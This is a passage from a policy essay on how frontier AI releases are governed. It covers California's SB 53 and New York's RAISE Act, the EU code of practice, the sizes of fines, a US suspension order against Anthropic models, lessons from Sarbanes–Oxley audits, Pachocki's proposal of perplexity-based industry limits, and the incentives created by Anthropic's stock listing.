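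SB 53 mostly requires a developer to keep its own promises. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a limit in launch week and explain the change later, which might embarrass the company but would happen after the model was already on sale.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. This version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace the text with SB 53's wording. According to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, her rewrite removed the higher penalties and key measures on potentially harmful models. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents.

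Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their value will depend on how specific developers' promises are, because an auditor can't check much against a promise of "sufficient" safeguards. Mandatory audits could even encourage vaguer frameworks, since companies that promise less specific safeguards have fewer ways to fail.

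The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set beforehand. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and, with some exceptions, arrange for independent evaluation. The developer still decides what is acceptable, but the AI Office has technical staff and reads the developer's reasoning, including parts that the public never sees. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

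The penalties vary widely. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), or about $184 million a day. At that rate, this is how long the company would take to earn each maximum fine:

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
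| White House accord | Nobody | None | – |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 8 to 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | More than 5 days |

The EU figure applies the 3% to Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on the whole year would be larger. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than a fine. The American states' fines are too small to affect a decision about launching a week early. If the laws influence that decision, it is probably through lawsuits, bad publicity and the reluctance of a company's lawyers to let it break any law.

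### Can a government stop a release without a statute?

The US government was directly involved in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, although Congress had passed no law requiring approval. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme to examine frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

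The government also used compulsion. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, three days after the company published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The suspended models were still unavailable later that month when a newsletter published *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Critics object that this amounts to licensing without law. A licensing statute normally sets out what a company must prove, how long officials have to answer and where the company can appeal. Without those rules, a developer cannot prepare its evidence in advance, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted in response to a danger or out of a grudge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the suspension, but a published standard would have made the suspicion that it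 did easier to dismiss.

Officials can answer that legislation takes years while a new model can become dangerous in months, and that they may know of threats they cannot disclose. A government order also prevents management override, since the chief executive cannot waive it. These are reasonable arguments for emergency powers with a time limit, but weaker ones for settling ordinary releases by private negotiation, where a company with friends in government might get approval faster than a careful one without them.

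A suspension also comes only after release, and it leaves the developer free to train a more capable model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts the June order with what it calls a governed pause, which would take effect before release and apply to building the next model.

A statute could also place companies under continuous supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Thresholds based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, can quickly go out of date. A product's dangers may also come from several models and tools working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that US law already regulates financial firms and insurers as companies, because their risky products change quickly too. Officials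 who already know how a developer tests its models would have less to learn in launch week, though they might grow too comfortable with the people they supervise.

### What happened when the law required audits of controls

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act is the best-studied attempt to make American companies keep their internal controls working. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. Under section 404, managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an external auditor must also give an opinion on them.

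Managers and auditors look for *material weaknesses*, faults in the controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. A company has to disclose a material weakness even if no error has occurred. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be to disclose that managers could skip a required test without anyone noticing, even if no dangerous model had been released as a result.

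The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The White House accord has no similar body.

Investors appear to value the disclosures. In a 2009 study, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that investors demanded a higher return from companies with weak controls. After an auditor confirmed that a company's controls had changed, its cost of equity moved by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Companies therefore had a financial reason to fix their controls besides avoiding fines.

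The costs fell hardest on small companies. Peter Iliev (2010) compared firms just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. Firms that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but they paid much more for audits and lost market value overall. Weili Ge and colleagues (2017), however, estimated that small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in later earnings because they left faulty controls in place. Frontier developers are large enough that the time an audit takes should matter more to them than its cost.

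In the early years, many people complained that auditors were ticking boxes by testing long lists of minor controls. In 2007 regulators told auditors to focus on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. The average yearly cost of complying with section 404 then fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million, according to a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI auditors could similarly spend most of their time on the few tests used to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

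The most worrying finding for AI is that companies often report weak controls only after those controls have led to errors. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls. Only a minority had admitted to the faults at the time, and the proportion fell over the years, even though managers had to assess the controls and faced severe penalties for lying.

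John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act had caused the improvement was weak, and it was unclear whether its total benefits exceeded its costs. Researchers could not settle these questions after a decade, even with thousands of companies to compare, so they will find it much harder to answer the same questions about a handful of AI developers.

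Accounting auditors also have an easier job than auditors of AI developers in one respect, because they can check a reported sale against a contract and a payment. Auditors of an AI developer could catch waived tests and late reports in the same way, but they have no comparable record to show that a model is safe.

### Agreements to slow down together

Audits do not address competition from rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to coordinate its pace and on governments to cooperate. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Moran (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. How developers use the time matters, because a pause in which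 safety researchers lack computing power would only postpone the danger.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published an essay six days earlier saying that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before.

In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposed a way to define a common limit. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each correct next token. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the average loss is

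L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI published its models' loss on text taken from its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been setting, and the company expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki suggested that developers commit to not crossing agreed limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. One possible milestone was a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

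A numerical limit would be harder for a manager to reinterpret than a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards. It could also apply during training, before anyone has announced a launch. If every leading developer kept to the limit, none would need a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival releases a model with weaker ones.

However, perplexity does not reflect many gains in capability. Pachocki himself noted that letting a model reason in steps makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Developers who reached a limit would also have good reason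 to put more effort into those later stages.

Companies' scores are also difficult to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. If one model has a loss of 0.8 per token with four characters to a token, and another has 0.9 with five, the second has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per character (0.18 against 0.20). Measuring loss per character would fix this. Developers would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and embedded evaluators could run the test at every company. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity might not be exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, which doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency.

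Pachocki did not name a first limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not say how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. No other developer was reported to have agreed. Altman supported the idea and suggested discussing it under the White House accord. OpenAI later proposed that the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor the models.

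The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. In October his administration set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States in the lead. The argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most advanced AI will come from developers American regulators have no authority over. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to a delay of a few weeks to repair a faulty model, and it is no reason to skip an audit. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, so lawmakers may press for tougher rules against Trump's wishes.

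In June 2025, well before either proposal, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and that companies should make it safe by developing it in the open. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it doesn't give them more time to do so before a launch. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was defence against other AI systems, but he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Defenders may need a strong model to find flaws before attackers do. A common limit could allow for this by letting developers give defenders a restricted model while holding back the general release.

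Competition law is a further obstacle to agreements between rivals. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could look like one. Companies can usually share safety standards, but a joint promise not to train models beyond a certain point is legally riskier. A law that imposed the limit would remove that risk and also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.

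### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. To sell them, the company had to tell investors what could go wrong. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also told investors that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires regular judgement calls, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

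These disclosures have more legal weight than a blog post, because investors can sue if they are misleading. A listed company that said it completed every planned safety test, while its managers skipped some, would risk a lawsuit if the truth came out and its shares fell. But the law protects investors' money, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

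The Sarbanes–Oxley Act now also applies to Anthropic. Newly listed companies get a transition period, so its first external audit of financial controls will probably appear in early 2028. The audit will not cover model safety, but a listed company must also have procedures that bring important information to its senior managers in time for its public reports. That rule would make it hard to leave middle managers to handle a containment failure serious enough to affect the share price.

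Ordinary shareholders cannot vote to force a launch at Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This duty allows directors to delay a release at a financial cost but does little to make them do so, since under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

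Shareholders can still sell their shares, which opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, so investors evidently expect rapid growth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status. Managers also have to report quarterly results, where a delayed model shows up as missing revenue.

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, or about $191 million a day, slightly more than its daily revenue in the third quarter. But its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, so a delay of a few weeks would not threaten its survival. The pressure is more likely to come from the growth it needs to meet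 the rest of its commitments.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model it had doubts about while generally keeping up with its rivals.

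The listing also creates deadlines. Most existing holders, including employees, cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, and the co-founders must wait up to a year. If testers found a serious fault in a new model a week before the employees' restriction ended, announcing a delay could lower the share price just as thousands of their colleagues were about to sell. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping major release decisions away from those dates, or by requiring that the people who approve a release have no shares to sell in the following month.
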